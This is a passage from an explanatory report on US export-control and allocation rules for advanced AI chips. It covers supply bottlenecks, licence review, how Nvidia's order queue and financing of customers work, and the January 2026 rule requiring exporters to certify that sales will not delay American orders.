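# Government rules on who gets advanced AI chips first, and whether they change what chipmakers do

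## What AI chip allocation is and how governments can affect it

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors for training and running AI models, powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell series are the best-known examples. Allocation is the decision about how many chips each customer receives and when. The vendor normally makes this decision, and because orders exceed supply, it works through a queue. Governments, especially that of the United States, have begun to intervene. An allocation rule is any government requirement that affects the decision, whether it ranks buyers, caps quantities or attaches conditions to a sale.

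### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Most companies that sell AI chips design them and contract out the manufacturing. Nvidia and AMD sell their processors widely. Google designs its tensor processing unit (TPU) with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the manufacturing. It holds almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank IFP.

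A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. TSMC prints the logic dies on silicon wafers. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory into a single unit. Almost all leading American designs rely on TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

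Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the large cloud companies, are the biggest buyers. Smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, called neoclouds, buy less. AI laboratories rent most of their computing power from both groups. In a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the analyst Dylan Patel named OpenAI and Anthropic as the clouds' biggest customers. Governments also buy chips for defence and national computing projects. IFP estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a rule that puts American buyers first favours the group that already takes most of the supply.

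Some companies both make AI chips and buy them from others. Google makes TPUs but also installs large numbers of Nvidia chips because, as Patel explained, it cannot get enough TPUs manufactured to fill its data centres. A shortage of one chip design therefore increases demand for another.

Allocation happens in two stages. TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers, and each designer then divides its chips among customers. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon's chip unit had recently gained a larger share of one production line. Government rules mostly address how designers choose among customers, but the number of chips a designer can allocate is limited by its supply from TSMC and the memory makers.

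### Why supply cannot rise quickly

Chip factories take the longest to build. Patel estimated two to three years for a factory, compared with less than a year for a data centre. Leading-edge factories also need scarce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It can build about 70 a year, and Patel expected little more than 100 a year by 2030.

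He calculates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, filled with Nvidia's new Rubin chips, takes about 55,000 of the most advanced logic wafers. Each wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and the remaining logic wafers bring the total to around 2 million. A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes a little under 600,000 passes a year, so producing one gigawatt of capacity a year needs about three and a half tools. Seventy new tools a year could therefore add about 20 gigawatts to annual output, but only if none of them were used to make chips for phones and laptops.

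Memory supply is no easier to expand. IFP found that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out their capacity through 2026, and that new factories from SK Hynix and Micron would not reach mass production before 2027. Samsung planned to increase its output by nearly 50%, but mainly for the next generation of memory, which does little to increase supply for chips that use the current generation.

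Packaging can expand faster, though it too was short all year. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, as Wang reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). By October, the wait for packaging equipment had reportedly reached as long as eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The same article gives industry estimates that put TSMC's capacity at a little over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Nvidia is also putting billions of dollars into packaging lines at another Taiwanese firm, SPIL, an unnamed executive said in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*.

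Chip output depends on whichever input is scarcest, so more packaging does not always mean more chips. Likewise, spare memory is useless without the packaging to attach it. The shortage can also shift to simpler parts. In early December 2026, Broadcom was short of optical components and printed circuit boards as well as wafers and packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

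A company that orders late cannot get to the front of the queue with money alone. When Google wanted more TPUs than it had ordered, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10% for 2026, according to Patel, who says he reconstructed the exchange from supply-chain data. Nvidia had already placed orders it could not cancel.

### How making one chip displaces another

A factory that makes more of one product may have to make less of another, because different products use the same scarce inputs. IFP distinguishes two ways this can happen. Under unit rivalry, two chips use the identical part, so a part that goes into one can't go into the other. Nvidia's H200 and its more powerful B200, a Blackwell chip, use the same type of HBM stack, and Nvidia can decide by itself to move those stacks between the two products. Under capacity rivalry, the parts differ but are made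 with largely the same equipment. TSMC's production lines for the H200, for Blackwell and for the newest chips share 85 to 90% of their tools. Capacity rivalry takes longer to reduce the supply of other chips, because TSMC and the memory makers must first change what they produce.

IFP estimates that 100,000 additional H200s could delay roughly 75,000 B200s if the supply of high-bandwidth memory is completely fixed. A B200 uses eight stacks of this memory and an H200 uses six, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would equip 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the delayed chips would provide about 1.7 times as much computing power as the additional H200s.

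The estimate depends heavily on the condition that supply is fixed. That condition fits a year in which every memory maker has sold out, but it fits a longer period less well, because high memory prices give the makers a reason to expand capacity. The estimate also covers only new production. An H200 already in a warehouse uses no further wafers or packaging, and selling it abroad deprives an American customer only if that customer wanted it at the price offered. Still, Nvidia has treated the trade-off as real, reportedly moving manufacturing capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026.

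### How a US export licence works

The export licence is the US government's strongest tool for influencing this market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List and whether the destination requires a licence. If so, it applies to BIS, describing the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the application.

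The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a license review policy for each class of goods and destinations, and two such policies matter for AI chips. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewing agencies refuse an application unless the applicant overcomes a strong default against it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts with no default against it, though approval is still discretionary. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China from the first policy to the second, provided the exporter certifies, among other things, that the sales will not disrupt American orders. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

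A licence permits a sale but doesn't guarantee it, since the buyer's government may block the import or the vendor may lose interest. Outsiders rarely see the paperwork, which makes the system hard to judge. On 19 November 2026, however, Chairman Brian Mast used powers under the 2018 Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

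### Total processing performance

Export controls need a measure of how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each such computation as two operations. Data sheets usually include that doubling already, so the total is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip reaches different totals at different bit lengths, the highest counts.

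Calculating the H200's TPP from the speed NVIDIA lists gives twice the correct figure. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't use sparsity. The dense rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, the same figure the South China Morning Post quotes from Bernstein Research. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

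The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 that is enough to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class. This is below the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, which sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Calculating the H200's TPP without removing sparsity would wrongly give 31,664, which is above the ceiling. The B200 does exceed the ceiling, since IFP's ratio of 1.7 implies a TPP of about 36,000.

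The 2025 text requires a licence to send top-class chips anywhere in the world. That worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration does not enforce, though older requirements for China and other listed countries remain. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department added a licence requirement for five more countries in November 2026. The department would not have needed to do this if the worldwide requirement were in operation.

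### Four kinds of allocation rule

Licensing is one way to influence who gets chips, and governments have tried or proposed others. The American examples fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who is favoured | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate before export | Customers in the United States | An application to export chips such as the H200 to China or Macau under case-by-case review | In force since 15 January 2026 |
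| Right of first refusal | Buyers in the United States | A planned sale to a country of concern | Proposed in the GAIN AI Act; not law |
| Rated order | The government and contractors working on its priority programmes | A purchase order with an official priority rating | In force; the legal authority expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it |
| Country limit | Buyers in the United States and close allies | An export that would exceed a country's quota | Issued in January 2025; not enforced, withdrawal under way |

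A rule can fit more than one category. The January 2026 rule is mainly a certificate, but it also caps exports of a chip to China at half the volume of that chip shipped to American customers, so it is partly a country limit.

Two of the statuses could change within weeks. Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying chips, out of last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the AI Overwatch Act, to this year's bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

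The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes rated orders, which a supplier must accept and schedule ahead of its other work. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted in August included an extension to 11 December. That extension almost certainly took effect, because the funding law now in force runs to the same day, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and President Trump invoked the Act on 22 October, after the original expiry date (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A separate bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

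Country limits have the weakest standing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set quotas for much of the world, but the administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it. A former congressman who opposes new chip controls noted this with approval in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

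### When a rule makes a difference

A rule affects chip allocation only if it is a binding constraint, meaning that the vendor acts differently than it would have without the rule. If vendors would have done what the rule requires anyway, they can all obey it without any chip going to a different customer.

The effect of a right of first refusal for American buyers depends on what foreign buyers offer. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 chips and American customers want all of them at $30,000 each. If a Chinese buyer offers $28,000 each for 400, the vendor sells all 1,000 to the Americans with or without the rule. If the Chinese buyer offers $35,000 each, 400 chips go to China without the rule. With the rule, if American buyers may still pay $30,000, all 1,000 stay in the United States and the vendor earns $2 million less.

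The effect of a rule is harder to determine in real cases, because nobody can observe what the vendor would have done without it. Nvidia reportedly shifted capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026, two months after the certificate requirement took effect. The rule's drafters wanted this kind of result, but Nvidia might well have made the shift anyway, because it was still waiting for Beijing to approve H200 imports and American customers wanted more Rubin chips than it could supply. Other clauses of the same rule have clearer effects. One requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment before export, a step with no obvious commercial reason.

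## How chip vendors decide which customers are served first

Most disputes about who gets AI chips first concern Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to have described its queue more openly than any rival has described its own. He says customers wait their turn and cannot pay to move ahead. No public evidence directly contradicts him, but Nvidia also helps some customers finance their chips and data centres, and it secures much of its supply years before a customer's order reaches the front of the queue.

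### From forecast to shipment

Huang gave his fullest account in April 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*. (The analyst Dylan Patel is a different person.) In order, the steps are:

1. Nvidia and the customer forecast how many chips the customer will want and when. Chips and data centres both take a long time to build, so this happens well before any sale.
2. The customer places a purchase order. A forecast alone gives it no claim on supply.
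3. The order joins a queue, which Nvidia works through first in, first out.
4. Nvidia considers whether the customer can install the equipment. If the data centre or some other component isn't ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first.
5. Nvidia ships the chips at the price it quoted, even if demand has risen since.

Suppose Nvidia can ship 10,000 chips a month from October, and three customers have each ordered 10,000, one in January, one in February and one in March. If the January customer's building has no power in October, Nvidia ships to the February customer instead. By November the building is ready. If the January customer has kept its place in the queue, it gets its chips that month. If it has gone to the back, the March customer is served first and the January customer waits until December. Huang did not say whether a customer that isn't ready keeps its place.

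Huang defended the readiness check as a way of keeping Nvidia's own output moving. That makes sense, since chips sitting outside an unfinished building do no computing. But the check leaves Nvidia with discretion, because Nvidia judges who is ready and Huang said only that it "might" serve someone else first. Forecasting also involves judgement, because Nvidia buys parts long before it ships chips. If Nvidia leaves a customer out of its forecasts, it may not have the parts to fill that customer's order, even if the order came early.

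Huang had described allocation more loosely on an earlier earnings call, in February 2024, when he said that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and "to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He did not define fairness, which could mean giving every customer part of what it wants, whereas a strict queue fills the first order completely before the second gets anything. Avoiding unnecessary allocation resembles the readiness check, since both mean holding chips back from a customer that can't use them yet. Nvidia may have changed its practice between the two statements, or Huang may have described much the same practice in simpler terms.

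The 2024 account also included an advantage for large buyers. Huang said that the big cloud companies, which then accounted for 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew what products were coming, and when and in what quantities they would be supplied. He presented this openness as a way to help customers plan. It also lets them order early and have a suitable building waiting, so they may be served sooner without Nvidia breaking the order of the queue.

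Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia divides scarce chips among smaller clouds to make sure they survive. Huang rejected the premise and traced the idea to an article about a dinner at which Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk supposedly begged him for chips. He said the dinner took place, but the two men didn't beg and only had to place an order.

### How Nvidia's money affects the queue

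Nvidia supplies some of the money its customers need to order chips. According to reports Dwarkesh Patel cited in an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company has invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in CoreWeave, and has promised CoreWeave up to $6.3 billion in further backing. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that two other AI cloud companies, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are.

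This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia merely taking orders as they arrive. Huang replied that these firms came to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia does not pick winners. He said that when it invests in one AI laboratory, it invests in all of them. But the reported sums for OpenAI and Anthropic show that it does not support them equally. Even if Nvidia filled orders neutrally, its investments would still have influenced who could afford to place them.

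Nvidia's money can also affect the readiness check. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee payments connected with a data-centre campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The plan covers nine buildings and about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. With some exceptions, the campus will house only Nvidia's equipment, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect when a building is complete and ready for service. Nvidia's exposure could reach $105 billion but will fall as OpenAI pays its rent.

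Such a guarantee makes it easier for the developer to borrow, so OpenAI is more likely to have a powered building when its chips are due. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that land, power and building shells would be a priority when the company considers future financing. Customers must have all three before Nvidia will ship. The Ohio guarantees can't explain who received chips in 2026, since the first is not due to take effect until Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by November 2026.

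Nvidia has a different arrangement with smaller clouds, or neoclouds. Under agreements worth up to $32 billion, it sells them hardware and also takes part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of its commitments if the cloud company fails to raise the money or put the equipment into service, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. An ordinary customer pays Nvidia once for a chip, while one of these partners may keep paying for years. This gives Nvidia a reason to serve the partner first, though nothing in these disclosures shows that it has.

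Kress defended the investments in August as a limited risk with excellent expected returns, Fortune (2026) reported. She expected AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. If one of them scaled back its plans, she said, Nvidia could use the equipment for other business because its platform is "fungible". The same flexibility lets Nvidia pass over a customer whose building is late, because the next customer can usually take the same product.

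Nvidia disclosed in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that competition regulators, including those of the European Union and China, had asked about its efforts to allocate supply and its investments in AI developers. A request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing. Investigators would presumably want records matching order dates to delivery dates, which outsiders don't have.

ABC Color reported that Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter, and that the capacity supports the company's own research, from chip design to software for self-driving cars. Nvidia might need to rent less if it kept the first chips for itself. However, Huang says Nvidia deliberately avoids running its own cloud because other firms can do it, and renting capacity also gives those firms income. The increase is consistent with Nvidia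 being short of its own chips, but doesn't prove that it is.

### What the sales figures show

It is hard to tell from Nvidia's sales figures whether it favours its biggest customers, because the company distinguishes direct customers from indirect ones. Direct customers, such as the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta, buy from Nvidia and often build the chips into servers for others. Indirect customers, such as cloud companies, buy the finished systems, as TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* explained.

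A few direct customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to July 2025, two unnamed direct customers accounted for 39% (23% and 16%). In the first half of fiscal 2027, to July 2026, the top three accounted for 44%, according to OKDIARIO's *NVIDIA depende de un puñado de gigantes*. In the latest figures, for the quarter to 25 October 2026, the top three accounted for 36% (14%, 11% and 11%). One server maker may supply a dozen clouds, and one cloud may buy through several server makers, so these shares don't show how many of the chips each company uses.

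Nvidia's breakdown of data-centre sales by customer type is more useful. The largest cloud operators, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of equipment in the October quarter, about 56% of the total. AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises together bought the remaining $47.5 billion. Their purchases had grown by 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the hyperscalers, and their share of data-centre sales had risen from around 31% to 44%, Libnanews calculated.

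That pattern could arise because Nvidia is steering chips towards smaller customers, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested, or because those customers have raised more money and ordered more chips. Nvidia reports neoclouds together with factories and banks, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. The shift has also been uneven. Between the July and October quarters, hyperscaler purchases grew by 23% and the other group's by only 18%.

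Nvidia also began shipping Vera Rubin, its newest platform, in volume in the October quarter. Its hyperscale partners got the new systems running in about a month, roughly half the time they had needed for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia serves prepared customers first, a product launch should favour companies with that sort of experience. One quarter is weak evidence, but it fits Huang's account of the readiness check better than a policy of protecting small clouds.

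### Why Nvidia rations by queue and not by price

Huang says Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, which he considers bad business. It sets a price, and customers decide whether to buy. The textbook response to a shortage, by contrast, is to raise the price until demand falls to match supply.

Nvidia is absorbing higher costs for memory and other components so that it can honour existing orders at the agreed prices. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to between 71% and 72% in the next. On the roughly $130 billion of revenue it expects that quarter, the drop would reduce gross profit by $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion. Holding prices accounts for only part of the drop, because the change to a new product also affects the margin.

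Nvidia honours existing quotes but plans new prices for fiscal 2028. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not disclosed the size of the changes or which products they would affect. An early order therefore secures a price as well as a place in the queue, and a company that orders later may pay more for the same chip.

Black-market prices are one clue to how much more Nvidia could charge. Servers containing its B300 chips sold in China for around $1 million in mid-2026, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web (2026). But smugglers charge extra for the risk of arrest, and their customers can't buy the servers lawfully. An auction among American companies would probably produce a lower price, though there is no public way to know how much lower.

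Nvidia still has good reasons to charge less than customers would pay. A cloud company spends heavily on land, power and buildings before its chips arrive, which leaves it in a weak position to bargain if the vendor then raises the price. Customers who expected this would build less, or design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Huang's talk of being "dependable" is partly a sales pitch, but a reputation for keeping to quoted prices makes it safer for customers to build around Nvidia's products.

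Customers also order closer to what they need when they trust the vendor. A customer that needs 1,000 chips but expects the vendor to deliver only half of any order will order 2,000. If every customer does the same, the vendor sees twice the real demand and may commit to twice the memory and packaging it can sell. When supply improves, customers cancel the surplus. Robison noted in 2024 that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. A predictable queue reduces the temptation to over-order but doesn't remove it, because customers still gain by ordering early.

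Finally, an auction would probably concentrate sales among the richest buyers, some of which compete with Nvidia. If Nvidia's prices rise, Google can move work to its TPUs and Amazon to its Trainium chips, but a neocloud built around Nvidia's hardware has no such alternative. Keeping many of these smaller companies in business gives Nvidia other customers and weakens the largest buyers' bargaining position. It also lets software developers find Nvidia chips wherever they rent computing power, which Huang regards as the company's main strength.

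Huang cites Anthropic as an example of what happens when Nvidia fails to support a customer. Anthropic needed billions of dollars early on, and Google and Amazon provided the money when Nvidia did not. In return, Anthropic used their computing power. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that not investing was his mistake and that he would not repeat it. The episode helps explain why Nvidia has invested so much in its customers even though it says it does not want to be a financier.

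How vendors choose between customers matters for the design of allocation rules. A vendor that really does charge everyone the same price and keep a queue will not favor a Chinese buyer who offers to pay more than American customers do. It will decide based on who ordered first and who has a building ready, and a foreign customer could get ahead of an American one on either basis.

### How supply is reserved years ahead

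By the time a customer reaches the front of Nvidia's queue, the company has already made some of the most important allocation decisions with its own suppliers. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity stood at $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion on 25 October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts that run for several years. The commitments fall due as follows, according to Tom's Hardware:

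| Nvidia's fiscal year | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter means that its products cost it about $29 billion. Its commitments for fiscal 2028 average about $51 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough, since component prices are rising and not everything Nvidia buys in a year goes into that year's sales. Even so, Nvidia has clearly reserved enough supply to expand a great deal. It has not sold all of that output, however, and would still owe its suppliers the money if demand fell.

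Nvidia reserves capacity well down the supply chain. Besides its investment in SPIL, it has an agreement worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, an American packaging company. The Taiwanese firm Kinsus makes substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the machine. It will set aside more than three and a half times as much capacity for Nvidia as it does now, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Kress said Nvidia could also pay suppliers in advance or give them other financial help to expand sooner.

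The chief executive of Micron, a memory maker, said in September 2026 that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of its output for the following year (finanzen.at, *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron*, 2026). A chip designer that now wants more memory must compete for the rest, persuade another buyer to give some up, or wait for a new factory.

Nvidia's relationship with TSMC is less formal. Nvidia is the largest customer for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips would take 60% of that process's capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Yet Huang said that the two companies have no legal contract after nearly 30 years of business and settle matters by "rough justice". He presumably meant that they have no master agreement, since Nvidia does place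 firm orders. If he is right, even reading TSMC's contracts would not show outsiders how it ranks its customers.

Huang also tries to persuade suppliers to build before he has signed anything, by telling their chief executives how large he expects the market to become. They invest because they believe Nvidia can sell whatever they make. A smaller designer can't offer the same assurance. Nvidia's size thus helps it secure parts, which helps it win customers and grow.

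Huang's view of the shortages deserves more caution, because he has an interest in reassuring customers that their orders will arrive and an equal interest in convincing suppliers that demand will last. He said in April that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years and that advanced packaging was "in fairly good shape". Three months later, TSMC's chief executive described it as extremely tight.

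### What AMD, Broadcom and Google disclose

AMD, Broadcom and Google do not appear to have published how they rank their customers. The public evidence is mostly large contracts. Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, and OpenAI has agreements with AMD. A contract that large can set a vendor's priorities for years because it reserves much of the vendor's future output before smaller customers order.

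Google has a harder choice than Nvidia because it must divide its TPUs between its own AI models, its cloud customers and outside laboratories such as Anthropic, which compete with those models. How it divides them is not public. Its early investment in Anthropic suggests that its investments and chip supply are linked, as Nvidia's may be. Huang claimed that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in TPUs and in Amazon's Trainium, but he was talking about his competitors.

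Broadcom has less room to choose between buyers of a finished chip because it develops processors to particular clients' specifications. It can't give one of Google's TPUs to a different company whose data centre is ready. It can still decide how to divide scarce wafers, packaging and engineers among its projects, and a rule about who may buy a finished product wouldn't cover that decision.

AMD sells standard products to many customers, so in principle it could run a queue like Nvidia's, but whether it does is unknown. Anyone who drafts an industry-wide rule based on Huang's description is generalising from what the head of one company chose to say about it.

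### Customers a vendor serves last or not at all

Export controls also affect vendors' priorities. Huang says that American laboratories get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest technology. For restricted markets, the company has at times designed separate, less powerful products. To make these, designers reduce an existing chip's speed or memory bandwidth until it falls within the performance limits in the export rules.

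The RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia made for China, shows the weakness of this approach. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies not to buy it, according to PC Gamer's *'I'm disappointed with what I see' says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang replied that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. A special product is a risky use of scarce capacity because, if the intended buyers drop out, the vendor may find few others that want a deliberately weakened chip.

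Vendors also screen individual customers. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it sells only to known partners and that products diverted to forbidden destinations get no support or updates, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. But the same article reports that American prosecutors accuse two people of sending hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips to China through the company ALX Solutions. ALX had reportedly bought more than 200 of the chips from Super Micro, a large server maker. Nvidia knew Super Micro well, but learned little from that relationship about Super Micro's own customers.

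Nvidia keeps an internal "no sell" list of buyers it distrusts. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025, and chief executive Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had learned of the decision only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. If that is correct, Nvidia's lawyers can stop sales to a major customer without Huang knowing. Nvidia does not publish the list, and a company on it may never find out what evidence Nvidia relied on.

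Members of Congress from both parties have doubted that anyone was in charge of Nvidia's export compliance. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible, while Teter had said it "wasn't him". Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia's controls probably suited a maker of video-game chips. But Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reported that he also said Teter had in many cases given detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government. Nvidia seems to have known a lot about its customers but not made clear who should act on that information.

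Nvidia responded to the criticism by announcing new measures on 30 November 2026. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It is hiring a chief compliance officer, and a team of former government officials will assess the security risks of its products, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*.

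Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre processors. Even if Nvidia earned $100,000 per chip, which is probably too high, its data-centre sales in the October quarter would amount to more than a million chips, so the tool would cover less than a tenth of that quarter's sales. The new requirement also leaves out American cloud providers, some of which operate data centres abroad.

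Nvidia has warned neoclouds to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia set this quota itself, and it applies to customers who rent chips from neoclouds and never deal with Nvidia, wherever the chips are. A neocloud that ignores the quota presumably risks its place in the queue for chips, although Nvidia has not said what the penalty would be.

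Refusing customers costs a vendor much less during a shortage. When the Commerce Department announced new export controls in November 2026, Kress said that Nvidia's performance should stay strong because demand far exceeded supply, NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported. If Nvidia can't ship to one buyer, another will usually take the chips. If supply ever caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose revenue on each customer it refused and would have more reason to relax its screening.

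### Where the chips are sold and where they are used

A government that wants to limit sales by country needs to know where the chips go, and revenue figures don't reliably show this. China accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January, according to The Next Web. Nvidia has since left China out of its forecasts for data-centre computing products. Culper Research, a firm that profits when the shares it criticises fall, alleges that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Senators cited the claim in a June 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

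Culper has a financial motive, and one percentage covers all of Nvidia's revenue while the other covers only part of it. Both could still be roughly accurate, because Nvidia's figure depends on how it assigns each sale to a country, while Culper tried to estimate where the demand came from.

An American cloud company might order servers for a data centre in Malaysia from a manufacturer in Taiwan, which buys the chips from Nvidia. The cloud company then rents the computing power to a client in China. One could reasonably say that Nvidia made the sale in Taiwan, where it sends the invoice; in the United States, where the cloud company has its headquarters; in Malaysia, where the chips are; or in China, where the client uses them.

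Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 sorted revenue by billing address and attributed 18% of the total to Singapore. But less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there, because customers used Singapore offices to handle invoices for equipment that went elsewhere. Sorting sales by the buyer's headquarters avoids this problem but, as Libnanews pointed out, does not show where the equipment operates. A quota based on either measure would be easy to meet on paper. To enforce one, officials would need delivery records and a way to check that the chips had stayed where they were delivered.

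## Certifying that an export will not delay American orders: the January 2026 rule

Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has offered case-by-case review to companies that want to export the H200 and similar chips to China. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' chip orders. Outsiders can't see a chipmaker's order queue, so the government depends heavily on what the chipmaker tells it.

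The House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed this "America First certification", expected it to put domestic customers first every time, and likened it to the GAIN AI Act, a bill with a more exact test of a vendor's backlog. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's statement that BIS would not approve a single H200 licence if it applied the rule in good faith, because American demand far exceeded supply.

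The government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. These approvals don't prove that any exporter certified falsely, since that depends largely on how one reads a few words in the rule.

### Which exports qualify

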